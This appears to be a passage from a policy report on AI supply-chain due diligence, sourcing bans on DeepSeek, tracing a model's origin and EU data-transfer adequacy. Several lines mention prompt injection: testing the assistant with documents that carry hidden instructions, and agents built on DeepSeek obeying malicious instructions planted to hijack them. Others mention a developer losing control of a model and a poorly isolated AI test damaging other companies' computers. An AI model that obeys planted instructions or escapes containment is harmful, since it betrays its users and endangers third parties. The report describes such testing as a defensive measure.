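Next, it identifies the risks. The bank lists every use of AI in its business and decides which ones need a closer look. Credit scoring is among the guidance's examples of high-risk uses, so the bank should ask the vendor and the developer about their own due diligence. The guidance suggests six subjects to cover, and the bank can verify only part of each answer:

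| What the bank asks | What it can check | Where it relies on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI standards have you promised to follow? | Public lists of signatories | Whether staff follow them |
| Which serious risks have you found? | Published test results and press reports | Whether unpublished tests or training records showed others |
| How do you decide which risks to address first? | Whether a written method exists | Whether managers still use it when a launch is close |
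| What have you done about them, and what comes next? | How the current model behaves in the bank's own tests | What changed in training, and how the developer isolates its experiments |
| How do you measure progress? | Whether newer versions do better in the same tests | The results of internal monitoring |
| How do you help people your system harms? | The contract and any public settlements | How the developer handles private complaints |

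If a developer refuses to answer, the guidance advises the bank to keep asking and, in the meantime, to consult academic studies, safety ratings, reports by charities and assessments that other companies have shared. These sources are useful when outsiders can test the model, but raters who want to know how a developer trains its models often have to rely on the same public statements as the bank.

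The bank must also work out how closely it is involved in each harm. If it uses the assistant's biased scores to reject applicants, it causes or contributes to the harm, and must stop and remedy it. Suppose instead that the developer bought training data from a firm whose workers suffered psychological harm while labelling violent images. The bank did not cause this harm, but the harm is "directly linked" to a product it uses, so it should press the vendor and developer to improve conditions. If it keeps buying for years and does nothing, under the guidance its link "may evolve into a contribution".

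The July break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. The models responsible included unreleased ones that no bank used, so the harm was probably not linked to the bank's loan assistant. Under the guidance, developers should consider risks that arise before they release a model. The bank can ask whether its supplier did so, but it could not verify most of the answer.

The bank then ranks the risks by how likely and how severe they are. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. Biased scores are fairly likely and affect many applicants, but the bank can reconsider its decisions. A developer losing control of a model is probably less likely but could be much harder to reverse. The guidance expects companies to monitor both kinds of risk, although the bank knows much more about biased scores.

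In the third step, the bank acts on what it has found. It can test the assistant with documents that contain hidden instructions and have loan officers review refusals. To influence the developer, it needs a clause in its contract with the vendor, which needs a matching clause from the developer. A vendor that spends a few thousand euros a year on the model is unlikely to get one. The bank could join other banks in asking for a single independent audit, much as phone makers rely on audits of smelters. It could also switch vendors, but that won't help if the new vendor uses the same model.

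The remaining steps are to track the results, publish them and provide a remedy. The bank can repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model, as long as the vendor tells it. It can publish how many refusals its staff reversed and reconsider the applications it wrongly rejected. But if it reports that the developer has improved its safety practices, it will usually be repeating the developer's own account.

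OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the method but was disappointed that the guidance omits many of AI's risks to people and the environment. The binding laws have a similar gap. The German act and the EU directive focus on recognised human rights and environmental harms, so they clearly cover forced labour by data workers but probably not a badly isolated AI test that damages another company's computers. A state that wants its banks to investigate how developers train and contain their models would have to add those subjects to the law.

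The directive could still apply directly to some developers, without involving a bank. A non-EU company with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover will have to investigate its own operations and suppliers, and a European authority will be able to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

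## Sourcing bans and the problem of tracing a model's origin

Due diligence laws usually let a company keep a supplier that gives poor answers, provided the company presses for better ones. Other laws ban certain sources outright. The strictest make the buyer prove that a product didn't come from a banned source, which rules out any product whose origin the buyer can't trace.

### The presumption against goods from Xinjiang

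The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but for most of that time customs officers needed evidence against a particular producer before they could stop its goods. They could rarely get it in Xinjiang because independent inspectors can't operate freely in that region of western China, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and put many of them to work. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, reverses the burden of proof. Customs officers now presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list.

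An importer can free a stopped shipment by showing that nothing in it came from the region or a listed company, or that no forced labour went into the parts that did. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*, the evidence must be "clear and convincing". This is stricter than the usual civil standard, under which a claim only has to be more likely true than not. The presumption also applies to materials that pass through other countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* explains. A shop that imports T-shirts from Vietnam may have to trace the cotton through the sewing factory, the fabric mill and the spinner to the farm.

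By December 2023, customs had stopped 6,315 shipments and released 2,724 of them, or 43%, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023). In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, customs stopped about 7,325 shipments and released only about 6.5%, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). By early 2026, customs had stopped more than 18,000 shipments since 2022, worth $3.81 billion. Holland & Knight (2026) counts 17,651 detained shipments between October 2024 and April 2026 alone, which is hard to reconcile with that total.

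The low release rate doesn't mean that forced labour went into the other 93.5%. An importer with a $20,000 shipment may decide that tracing it would cost more than the goods are worth, and send it to another country. The value of the shipments customs flags has also fallen, from an average of $357 million a quarter in fiscal 2023 to $69 million in the last quarter of 2025 (Miller, 2026, *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*). Importers of expensive goods may have cleaned up their supply chains, or customs may have changed what it looks for. Political priorities matter too. The Capitol Forum's *Trump's U.S. Customs & Border Patrol Reduced Policing Forced Labor Violations* found that customs made 40% fewer stops from March to July than in the same months a year earlier.

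There is good evidence that Xinjiang's cotton reaches Western shops through other countries. *Laundering Cotton* (2021), by Laura Murphy and colleagues at Sheffield Hallam University, was published just before Congress passed the act. It used shipping records to trace cotton from Chinese companies that buy in Xinjiang, and identified more than 50 manufacturers in countries such as Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh that bought their yarn or fabric and supplied about 100 international brands. The records could not show which bale ended up in which shirt. Chemical tests can help identify where a product's cotton grew, because cotton carries traces of the local water and soil. Reuters reported in May 2024 that two testing companies had found traces of Xinjiang cotton in nearly a fifth of the products they sampled from American and other retailers. More than half of the products with these traces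 had labels that gave the United States as the cotton's only origin. The companies have a commercial interest in the findings because they sell such tests, and their sample was not random, but the result suggests that many importers' paperwork is wrong.

The act has also led some producers to split their output. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023) describes Chinese solar companies that set up supply lines free of Xinjiang material for American customers and kept using the material for everyone else. This satisfies American law without necessarily reducing forced labour. A producer in Xinjiang also has little to gain by improving conditions, because the presumption covers the whole region and the producer would struggle to prove the improvement. The older forced-labour ban, which names individual producers or products, gives producers more reason to improve. Holland & Knight mentions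 a palm oil order that customs relaxed after finding that the producer had dealt with the forced-labour concerns.

### Chinese cameras and the firms that use them

Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 restricts federal purchasing instead of relying on border checks. It names five Chinese makers of telecoms and surveillance equipment: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Part A took effect in August 2019 and stops agencies from buying any system in which these companies' products are an essential component, according to the government's guide, *Section 889 Policies*.

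Part B followed a year later and is much broader. The consultancy EY explains that it stops agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. If the Denver bank processes payments for a federal agency, it can't use Hikvision cameras in its branches' security system.

Part B requires much less proof than the forced-labour act. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means checking the information it already has, and then declare the result, but it doesn't need an audit. Even so, the government forecast in 2020 that contractors would spend roughly $12 billion on Part B in the first year and more than $2 billion in each later year. Actual spending may have been very different. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), a business lobby, warned that extending the rule to contractors' parent companies and subsidiaries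 would dramatically increase the burden.

Federal agencies now seem to have very little of the equipment. Six departments searched for it in late 2025 for GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026). Four found none connected to their networks, the Pentagon found three devices, and the Department of Energy found one possible case.

The searches covered only the five companies' own names, because no authoritative list of their affiliates exists. Such searches can leave out a lot. In an earlier count, in 2019, the Pentagon found just over 300 networked surveillance devices made by the five companies, but about 1,500 once it added affiliates and other firms whose products turned out to qualify. Officials also told GAO that manufacturers didn't like to share details of their suppliers.

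Agencies often take sellers at their word on Part A. Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* (2023) describes one example, a purchase of Lenovo computers by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some sellers lie about where their products come from. An American company called Aventura sold Chinese surveillance equipment to government customers as its own, and investigators later found some of it in Treasury buildings. Prosecutors charged Aventura in 2019, and it pleaded guilty in 2024. GAO did not examine how well contractors obey Part B.

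### Bans on DeepSeek

The American government has begun to treat AI models in the same way. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and to remove any they had. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. The order became public only in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). If the 60 days ran from July, the deadline had passed four weeks earlier.

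DHS gave security reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad legal powers to access private companies' systems, so an official's prompts could reach Chinese intelligence. The department added that the models might contain malware and that researchers had found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Federal contractors are partly restricted. Under the standard clause for orders of this type, a contractor may not supply a banned product or use it to perform a federal contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. A contractor that finds a banned product must tell the agency within three business days, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order*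 (2025). This ban is narrower than Part B of Section 889. The Denver bank could keep using DeepSeek in its marketing department, but not in its federal work.

Other bans are older or broader. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and Virginia's order also covers contract employees, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea restricted it on government computers the same month as New York and Virginia. Congress has banned it from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including contractor-run ones, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon may not buy goods or services that include anything made by companies on its list of Chinese military companies, even through a subcontractor, according to Faegre Drinker's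 *The Intel Report* (2026). The Pentagon added Tencent, which publishes open-weight models, to that list in January 2025.

None of these bans requires a safety test. DeepSeek can't regain access to federal offices by making a safer model, and an American model that ignores its instructions faces no similar barrier. The government did have evidence to support a rule based on test results. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them. A ban on any model above a set failure rate would also have excluded that model, and it would have given DeepSeek a specific problem to fix. But DeepSeek gives its models away, so it has few federal sales to lose.

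### What federal buyers ask of AI vendors

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, first tried to exclude all foreign AI. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. The clause would have barred contractors from using any foreign component, including open-source models, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that even American companies use foreign developers, data and open-source software, so hardly any modern product would qualify.

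The requirements in a revised June draft covered the whole supply chain, including model developers that had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Industry objected again. An executive at the chip maker Nvidia wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the version that took effect in October 2026 largely accepts this argument. It applies only when the government is buying AI, and its duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer whose downloaded model runs on the vendor's own servers never handles that data, so it would have no duties under the clause. The vendor still has to consider foreign control. It need not pass those requirements down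 for fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the parameters, but this exception does not cover models that are only open-weight. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's best-known models are only open-weight, as are several American ones.

One term, which resembles an alignment standard, requires the vendor to tell the government within seven days about any significant change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful. The government can also run its own tests and suspend the model at any time. A bank could copy these terms almost word for word. But the clause sets no minimum level of safety, and a vendor can report a change only if the developer tells the vendor about it. Much of the remaining text covers government data and a requirement that models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, which replaced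 earlier wording against "partisan or ideological judgments".

Federal buying power can also work against a developer's safety limits. In early 2026 the government ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded to use them for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was then threatening to blacklist Anthropic without placing similar restrictions on its Chinese rivals. Supporters of the government's position could argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Either way, a developer that fears losing its largest customer has a reason to relax its limits.

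### How a model's origin gets lost

Suppose the vendor of the loan assistant wants to sell it to a federal agency that guarantees loans to small businesses. The vendor must be able to say that the assistant contains nothing from DeepSeek. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls such third-party products a major tracking challenge.

The easiest case is re-hosting, in which another company runs an unaltered copy of the model. Microsoft and AWS have offered DeepSeek's models from their own data centres since early 2025. An official's prompts then stay with the American host, which removes the main concern behind the order, though any flaw in the model remains. The order still bans the product, but the agency may not notice that the product uses a DeepSeek model, because the assistant's screen shows only the vendor's name and the vendor can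 switch models overnight.

A vendor may also build a new model on top of someone else's without saying so. In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base. Within days, a user found an identifier in the software that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. TechCrunch reported that Cursor confirmed this and that one of its founders called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised partner, so nobody seems to have broken a licence. But until the user's discovery, Cursor's customers had no way to know that a fault in Kimi might also affect them. They found out only because Cursor had left the identifier in place, and a company trying to hide a model's origin would be more careful to remove it.

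The case also shows that origin is a matter of degree. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's base model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much. Under the European Commission's one-third threshold, Cursor would count as the provider of a new model. A customer worried about hidden flaws from the original training would still want to know that Moonshot trained the base model.

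Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also makes a model's origin harder to trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that it had trained on answers from its own model R1. An American firm could do the same with no contact with DeepSeek beyond downloading R1. It is unclear whether DHS would consider such a product "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

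Chinese companies may also have distilled American models. Bot Mutiny reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from leading American models. If the accusation is right, some of the behaviour that buyers see in Chinese models comes from American ones.

### What public records show

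Public documents can reveal many of the links between companies. The map that Cen and colleagues published in November 2026 covers about 9,700 organisations. Their software searches the web month by month, and a language model extracts each relationship and links it to its source. A buyer can look up a vendor and see which developers it has announced deals with.

The map is much thinner for small companies than for large ones. When the researchers dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, only 4,520 remained. The map also leaves out private deals, and a vendor that conceals its base model won't issue a press release about it. The search started from a set of developers that didn't include Moonshot, so the map may be weaker on links like the one Cursor left out.

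Model-sharing sites should be more useful, because a developer who uploads a fine-tuned model can name its parent, but many don't. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied the largest site, Hugging Face, in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. Fewer than half of the models had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, although those that did accounted for about nine tenths of downloads. Only about one card in six had anything in the section on limitations, and slightly fewer had anything in the section on evaluation. A buyer that sticks to popular models will therefore usually find a card, but often won't learn the model's limitations from it.

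Licences also get lost or changed. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 datasets used to train language models. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) followed licences from 1.6 million models into the software built on them. In 35.5% of cases where software used a model, the software's makers had replaced restrictive terms with more permissive ones. A missing or altered licence doesn't hide a model's origin by itself, but a vendor that has lost the licence has often lost the model's other paperwork too.

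### Testing a model's ancestry

A buyer without reliable records could test the model. The simplest test is to ask the model who made it, but the answer is unreliable. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text generated by ChatGPT.

A tester with access to an unaltered copy of a model can check whether another copy is identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from the whole file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so the test fails for any model that has been fine-tuned, however lightly.

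Comparing parameters works much better on altered copies. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated parameters, while fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only a little. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) compared 21 open-weight models in all 210 possible pairs and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The paper also presents a second test that still works if somebody rearranges the parameters or retrains some of the layers. In this respect a model is easier to trace than tin, because fine-tuning leaves evidence of the model's origin, while smelting destroys evidence of where the ore came from. The tester needs both sets of parameters, however. DeepSeek's are public, but the vendor may refuse to hand over its own.

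If the tester can only send prompts and read the answers, it can compare how the two models behave. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe a method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*:

1. Give the suspect model and the possible parent the same unfinished sentences.
2. Count how often they choose the same next word.
3. Count how often unrelated models agree with the possible parent.
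4. Flag the suspect if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than the unrelated models do.

In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models the method flagged were descendants, and it found 80% to 90% of all descendants. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, so the method may perform differently on the products that agencies buy. A vendor's hidden instructions could also change a model's answers.

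When few products break the rule, even a test this accurate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 products, of which 40 contain a banned model. If the test catches 85% of those 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it correctly flags 34 products, misses six and wrongly flags 48. These results are good enough for deciding whom to question, but they fall well short of clear and convincing evidence.

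Distillation is the hardest kind of copying to detect. A model trained from scratch on another's answers shares none of its parameters, so comparing parameters won't reveal the connection. Similar answers might mean that one model learned from the other, or that both learned from the same web pages. The best evidence is usually in the original developer's records, which show who sent millions of unusual requests but aren't available to buyers.

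A government could refuse any model whose origin the vendor can't prove, which would leave most of this work to vendors, as the forced-labour act does. A vendor that runs its own model could let an independent laboratory confidentially compare the model's parameters with those of every banned open-weight model. That would probably cost far less than tracing cotton to a farm. But a vendor that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have the parameters, so it would need the developer's cooperation. A small vendor may not get it, and would then lose the sale even if its product contained nothing banned.

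## Data adequacy: access that depends on another country's law

The bans on DeepSeek depend on who made the product. EU data protection law also limits what European firms can do, but its conditions for sending personal data abroad depend on the receiving country's law. An American company with excellent security can lose European customers because of what US law allows intelligence agencies to do, and only the US government can fully remove the problem.

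### Three ways to send data abroad

Suppose the Lisbon bank's loan assistant runs on servers in Virginia. Each application the bank submits is a transfer of personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The bank is responsible for the transfer, and if it breaks the rules, a regulator can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million.

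The bank should first check whether the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, a finding that the other country's rules protect people well enough for data to flow there freely. If it has, the transfer is legally the same as one within the EU, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*. The decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined a particular scheme, so the bank also has to check that the vendor is on the public list of members.

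Without an adequacy decision, most organisations use standard contractual clauses, which are model terms approved by the Commission. The vendor promises to protect the data, but a contract between two companies can't bind an intelligence agency. The bank must therefore also assess the destination's law and add safeguards where needed, as ISW Legal's *Transfers subject to appropriate safeguards* explains. Encryption is enough for a backup copy if only the bank holds the key, but it doesn't help with a loan assistant, because the model has to process the application unencrypted. In 2021 guidance, EU regulators wrote that they could not think of an effective technical safeguard for this kind of processing in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. The bank would have to stop sending the data to such a country.

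The clauses also take a lot of work. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023) note in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* that a firm must draft new ones whenever it changes what it does with the data, and that the fixed costs burden small firms most.

The last option is a short list of exceptions. A Portuguese travel agent can send a guest's name to a hotel in New York because the booking requires it, and people can consent to a particular transfer. Regulators interpret these exceptions narrowly, so the bank could not rely on them for thousands of loan applications.

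### Who decides whether a country is adequate

The Commission proposes an adequacy decision, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states then approve the text, and the Commission adopts it, according to a textbook from the University of Groningen. The European Parliament can object but cannot veto the decision.

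The foreign country must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Its law must protect people about as well in practice, but it doesn't have to copy the GDPR. The Commission has to consider the country's surveillance laws, its international commitments, and whether an independent authority enforces its privacy rules. It must review each adequacy decision at least every four years, and suspend or repeal it if the country's protection is no longer essentially equivalent.

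The Commission has been reluctant to use that power. In a single report in January 2024, it confirmed all 11 pre-GDPR decisions it was reviewing. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the two decisions that are no longer in force, both about the United States.

### Three agreements with the United States

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American agencies collected from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused because the European Commission had found in 2000 that companies in a scheme called Safe Harbour protected data adequately. Schrems went to court, and his case ended the scheme. A second case he brought later ended its successor. In both cases, the court found that American surveillance practices fell short of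 EU standards on privacy and legal redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

| Agreement | What the United States offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Harbour** (2000) | Companies certified that they followed seven privacy principles | Annulled in October 2015 (*Schrems I*): too few limits on official access to data, and no way for Europeans to challenge it |
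| **Privacy Shield** (2016) | More detailed principles, written assurances about surveillance, and an ombudsperson for complaints | Annulled in July 2020 (*Schrems II*): surveillance still went too far, and the ombudsperson could not bind the agencies |
| **Data Privacy Framework** (2023) | New limits on surveillance, and a review body whose decisions bind the agencies | In force; an appeal is pending |

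The changes followed the court's objections quite closely. In October 2022 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. It lets Europeans complain to an official in the intelligence services and then to a new Data Protection Review Court. Complainants learn only that the review either found no violation or had one corrected, not whether an agency spied on them.

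Congress did not write any of this into law. The review court sits inside the Justice Department and depends on an order that any president can change, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded. Agencies can still collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. noyb calls the new framework largely a copy of the earlier ones, while Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) describes the improvements as substantial. On surveillance, Verfassungsblog's view seems fairer, because a body that can give the agencies orders is much more useful than an ombudsperson who can't. But noyb is right that a president could remove that body by changing the order.

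Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He took a harder route than Schrems, whose cases came through national courts. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that Latombe had to prove both that the decision was unlawful and that it directly affected him. He lost on 3 September 2025 and appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds:

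- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
- A court that an executive order created is not one "established by law".
- American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.
- The president can secretly add to the purposes of bulk collection.

Microsoft has joined the case on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that Latombe was still waiting for a judgment as of 19 November 2026. Even if he loses, the framework will still be open to challenge, because the General Court judged it on the facts of 2023, while a case that arrives through a national court can take later events into account. Schrems has said that his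 lawyers are drafting such a case.

### A regulator the president can dismiss

The most important later event was the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The FTC is the consumer protection agency that polices companies in the framework. The European Commission's 2023 decision had relied on the rule that a president could remove the agency's members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

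A month later the European Data Protection Board's chair asked the Commission to "closely assess" what the ruling meant for the framework (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). noyb wants the Commission to withdraw its adequacy decision in an orderly way. Verfassungsblog points out that the Court of Justice has required the EU's own privacy regulators to be independent of government even when they supervise only private companies.

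Officials on both sides say little has changed. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and must do so. He added that few complaints would reach it, because the company, an independent dispute body and arbitrators deal with them first. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns companies' handling of data, not government surveillance, and does not affect standard clauses. BBB National Programs' *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* (2026) notes that the European regulators did not ask for a suspension. The IAPP opinion piece *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (2026) rejects the claim that the loss of the FTC's independence also undoes the surveillance review court.

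Klingvall's distinction matters to the Lisbon bank, which could switch to standard clauses if the framework fell only because of the FTC. If Latombe won on surveillance, the clauses would be at risk too, because the bank would have to assess the same American laws the court had just found inadequate. Greenstein's reply is weaker, because the EU requires an independent regulator, and an agency that enforces the rules this year could stop next year if the president told it to. A state that approved foreign AI laws would depend just as much on foreign regulators, but to check safety tests and incident reports instead of privacy.

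Verfassungsblog suggests that a new executive order protecting the part of the FTC responsible for European data would be an easy fix. Europeans may have reason to distrust such an order, because President Trump has already dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors the surveillance safeguards, allegedly in breach of Biden's order. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, writes that Trump dismissed two members without cause and that the case could affect other agencies.

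### Did other countries raise their standards?

South Korea is probably the best example of a country that changed its institutions. Its privacy regulator lacked independence and strong powers, which held up talks with the EU. A 2020 law turned the regulator into an independent agency with its own enforcement powers, and the Commission recognised the country's data protection as adequate in December 2021. The EU talks were not the only reason for the law, which also gave Korean companies more freedom to analyse data after removing names.

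Japan made a narrower change. Before it gained adequacy in January 2019, its regulator adopted extra rules that applied only to data from the EU. A Japanese company had to treat a Portuguese customer's trade union membership as sensitive, for example, but not a Japanese customer's. Since 2022, one of the extra protections, which covers data that a company keeps for less than six months, has applied to everybody.

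Japan also promised to stop companies from passing European data on to certain countries with weaker rules. Vink (2023) warns in *EU Data Adequacy and Digital Trade* that this conflicts with Japan's earlier promises in trade agreements to let data flow freely, so another country could bring a trade case against Japan. That country might well lose, because such agreements usually allow exceptions for legitimate public aims.

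Brazil passed a privacy law modelled on the GDPR in 2018 and moved its regulator out of the president's office in 2022. The European Commission published a draft adequacy decision for Brazil in September 2025.

For Britain, adequacy mainly discourages weakening its data protection rules. Britain had the EU's own rules when it left, but in 2021 the Commission recognised them as adequate for only four years, the first such decision with an expiry date. British ministers then had to design their reforms with the renewal in mind. The Commission began the renewal procedure on 22 July 2025, a month after the reforms became law, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission opens adequacy procedure for transfer of data*. It completed the procedure that December.

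These countries may have wanted stronger privacy laws anyway. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws in 2023, while the EU had recognised only 15 states or territories as adequate by 2021. Most of the 162 therefore passed their laws without gaining EU recognition, although some may have hoped for it. The United States, which had the most trade at stake, regained access through an executive order and a voluntary scheme for companies.

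### Do firms obey the transfer rules?

The EU had no adequacy decision for the United States between July 2020 and July 2023, which was a good test of whether firms would stop sending data there. Firms mostly kept sending it, relying on standard contractual clauses.

noyb filed 101 complaints about European websites that used American tools, many of them Google Analytics, which counts and tracks visitors. Austria's regulator found in a decision published in January 2022 that one website had broken the law, but it rejected the complaint against Google itself, because the transfer rules bind the sender and not the recipient. French and Italian regulators reached similar conclusions about other sites. In 2023 Sweden's regulator fined the telecoms company Tele2 12 million kronor, about 1 million euros, for using the tool.

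The regulators could act only against the customers of Google Analytics, who could not change the product. A bank that buys a foreign AI model is in a very similar position. In March 2022 Google announced that the latest version of Google Analytics would no longer store visitors' internet addresses. Google had other reasons to collect less data, but the complaints gave its customers a reason to ask for the change. Microsoft and other cloud companies began to offer storage and processing in Europe. That reduces transfers, though an American court may still order an American company to hand over data it controls abroad.

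The largest fines went to companies that sent data to other parts of their own group:

| Company | Regulator and date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland, May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Sent Facebook users' data to the United States under standard clauses that did not protect it from surveillance |
| TikTok | Ireland, May 2025 | €530 million, mostly for transfers | Let staff in China open European users' data without showing that Chinese law protected it well enough |
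| Uber | Netherlands, August 2024 | €290 million | Sent drivers' data to the United States for over two years without clauses or another legal basis |

Meta's fine was about 1% of its sales in the previous year. The Irish regulator also ordered it to stop the transfers within five months, but the Commission adopted the new framework seven weeks after the regulator announced its decision, so Meta never had to stop.

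Even the Commission has broken the rules. In January 2025 the General Court held it liable because a "sign in with Facebook" button on one of its websites had sent a visitor's data to the United States, and awarded the visitor 400 euros (Wery (2025), in *L’arroseur arrosé*). Regulators and campaigners chose all these cases, so the cases can't show what share of firms comply. They do suggest that an ordinary firm with an American supplier faces a low risk of a large fine.

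### What adequacy does to trade

Ferracane and colleagues used a gravity model to measure the effect on digital trade from 1995 to 2018. A basic gravity model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They tested whether trade between a pair of countries rose more than expected after the EU recognised one of them. They controlled for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year, such as a recession, and for any steady trend in trade between the pair. Their narrowest measure of digital trade covered computers and electronics along with software, publishing and telecoms services, and the broadest added business, finance, hotels, health and education.

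Adequacy was associated with about 6% more digital trade on average. The two American agreements accounted for this result, with a rise of about 8%, while the decisions on other countries had no significant effect. Digital trade between the EU and the United States was worth $264 billion in 2020, so 8% would be about $20 billion a year.

The estimate depends heavily on one trading relationship, and anything else that boosted transatlantic digital trade in the same years could have inflated it. When Ferracane and colleagues used a second set of trade data, the effect for the United States was significant only if they also allowed for effects a year earlier or later. Their separate case studies of Argentina and New Zealand found gains in both countries, with larger gains in Argentina.

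They also found that other countries with adequacy traded more with one another while an American agreement was in force, but the evidence is weak because the effect lost statistical significance under a stricter test. Meanwhile, about 7% of the digital inputs in these countries' exports, measured by value, shifted towards suppliers in countries with adequacy. Those suppliers probably gained partly at the expense of firms in countries without it.

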